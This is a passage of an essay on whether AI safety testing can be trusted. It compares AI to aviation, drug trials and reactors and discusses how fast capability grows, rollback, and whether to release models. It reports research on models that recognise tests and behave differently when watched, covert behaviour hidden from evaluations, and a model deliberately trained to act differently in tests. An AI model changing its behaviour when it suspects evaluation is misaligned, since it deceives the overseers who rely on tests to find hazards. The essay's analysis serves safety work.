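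It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores, and experiments in which altering the internal signal changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Li and colleagues add that a model might even behave worse in a test because it has worked out that simulated actions have no consequences.

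These findings may all be right, since they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. But the problem has prevented at least one assessment. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference between behaviour in tests and in use as

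ED = P(test) − P(use)

where P is how often the model shows the behaviour in question. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, then ED is −0.20, and the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20 = 25%. The model passed the test and the claim is false.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because they would only measure P(test) more precisely. This problem is worse than the usual doubt about whether a test resembles real service. Firing a bird into an engine may be a poor imitation of a real bird strike, but engineers have no reason to expect the engine to perform better when they are watching.

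A model that helps to build a weapon during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Tests that reveal a danger therefore keep most of their value, but a test that reveals none is less reassuring if the model may have recognised it. A developer who wants to release a model relies mainly on tests that reveal no danger.

### How long does experience stay relevant?

Downer attributes the accuracy of safety predictions for airliners to long service with designs that hardly change. AI models change much faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, according to METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

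The time horizon doubles in almost exactly 110 days, the typical gap between major releases, so on average each major release can handle tasks about twice as long as the one before. The first patient in the fialuridine trial to develop liver failure did so after 13 weeks, long enough for the time horizon to grow by nearly 80%. Among new drugs that turned out to have a safety problem, the problem took a median of 4.2 years to emerge, which is 14 doublings. Extending the trend that far would be unjustified, but few developers will still be offering today's models by then.

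The pace may also be increasing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

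These figures overstate how quickly experience goes out of date for some kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress may be slower where they cannot. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests for its own research, and that none was good enough. Naam found that performance on OpenAI's internal work improved much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would suggest. A year of experience with an AI that drafts letters may therefore remain useful, but experience with one that looks for flaws in software probably will not, because the model can check its own success and developers train it heavily on that task.

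A model can have a longer time horizon than its predecessor without being a new design. Successive models may share most of their training methods and safeguards, so a weakness in one is worth looking for in the other. Feakins and colleagues think established safety engineering methods still apply to AI, provided that developers use them from the start. If they are right, some of what a developer learns from one model, such as which training decisions reduced a hazard, should apply to the next. The developer would still need to check that those decisions had the same effect.

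Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update its model without telling the businesses that build products on it. An airline knows when a manufacturer replaces an engine, but a hospital that uses an AI service may not know that its two years of good results came from several different models.

### What AI developers can do that others could not

AI developers can gather some kinds of evidence far more easily than the builders of reactors or rockets. The Saturn V rocket flew only twice before it carried astronauts. METR's standard evaluation includes about 1,000 runs, which would take about a day if nothing broke but in practice take at least a week or two. By copying a model onto more chips, a developer can run millions of tests before release. These would rule out most common failures, at least in situations that resemble the tests, provided the model behaves the same way in tests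 as in real use.

Copying an AI system also copies its flaws, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards may defeat them all on the same day. Similarly, the six men who took the drug TGN1412 fell ill together because they shared a vulnerability to it.

Developers can also repeat an incident exactly. If a model deletes the wrong files at step 400 of a task, engineers who saved the state of the task can restart it from step 399 a hundred times, changing one thing each time, whereas the Challenger investigators had only one set of wreckage. The BORAX engineers destroyed their reactor when they deliberately pushed it to failure, but a developer can provoke the worst behaviour it can think of inside a sealed system and still have the model afterwards.

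They can also look inside a model, which offers one way around the problem of models recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The researchers had planted this difference in behaviour themselves, and one that arose by accident might be harder to find.

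Researchers disagree about how much further inspection can go. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in a blog post that the internal structure of these models may be easier to understand than people had thought. *Media Monitor* quotes a much less hopeful estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Inspection is already useful for checking a specific suspicion, but it cannot yet show that a model contains nothing dangerous.

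Finally, a developer can replace a faulty model with an earlier version within hours, an option no reactor operator has after a meltdown. The replacement stops new harm from the faulty model, but it does not recover stolen data or undo a payment.

### Should a developer withhold its model?

Withholding a model protects the public from many hazards, including those nobody has identified. Criminals cannot ask it for help, and a strange fault affects hundreds of employees instead of hundreds of millions of customers. If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses, there may be time to warn the people who need to prepare.

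The argument for release is that people find hazards by using a system. Fialuridine's danger appeared only after months of treatment, and foam strikes became visible only because the Shuttle flew. If a developer keeps each model to itself until it has built a far stronger one, the public will first encounter its work in its most dangerous form. Outsiders will have learned nothing from weaker versions, and they may not know how fast the company is progressing. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could plausibly have concluded that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

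Internal use can replace some of this experience. It shows how well a model handles long, messy work, which benchmarks measure badly. We know about the gap that Naam describes because OpenAI and Google measured how their own employees' tasks turned out. But employees of an AI company are unusual users. They know what the model is, they can usually spot its mistakes, and few of them want to commit fraud with it or have nobody else to talk to. A company could hire people to imitate fraudsters and isolated users, but they would try only what someone thought to ask for.

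Other developers' incidents are useful when the same hazard is likely to affect several models. Researchers have found test recognition, for example, in models from many companies. A developer with no products could learn about it from published work and check its own model for it.

An incident elsewhere is a reason to investigate, but the absence of incidents elsewhere is only weak evidence that a new model is safe. The good record of similar drugs, for instance, did not indicate what would happen in the Rennes trial. The strongest unreleased model may also have abilities that no public model has, in which case nobody else could have had the relevant incident.

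Companies also withhold much of what they learn, as Anthropic did with most of the key evidence behind METR's assessment. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants developers to publish the results of their internal use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Not wanting to help competitors is a fair reason to withhold details of how to train a better model, but a much weaker reason to withhold a description of how a model misbehaved, since other developers could use it to prevent the same failure.

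Whether release is worth the risk depends mainly on how bad the first serious failure could be. If it would probably be small and reversible, what the developer learns from a gradual release is likely to outweigh the harm to the public. If it could be a catastrophe, the developer would learn of the hazard too late, and should keep the model in-house under tight restrictions or not build it yet. For risks between these extremes, the developer could release a weaker model trained in the same way, much as Kairos is building a small test reactor before a commercial one. That would reveal some of the hazards the two models share, but not those that appear only in the stronger one.
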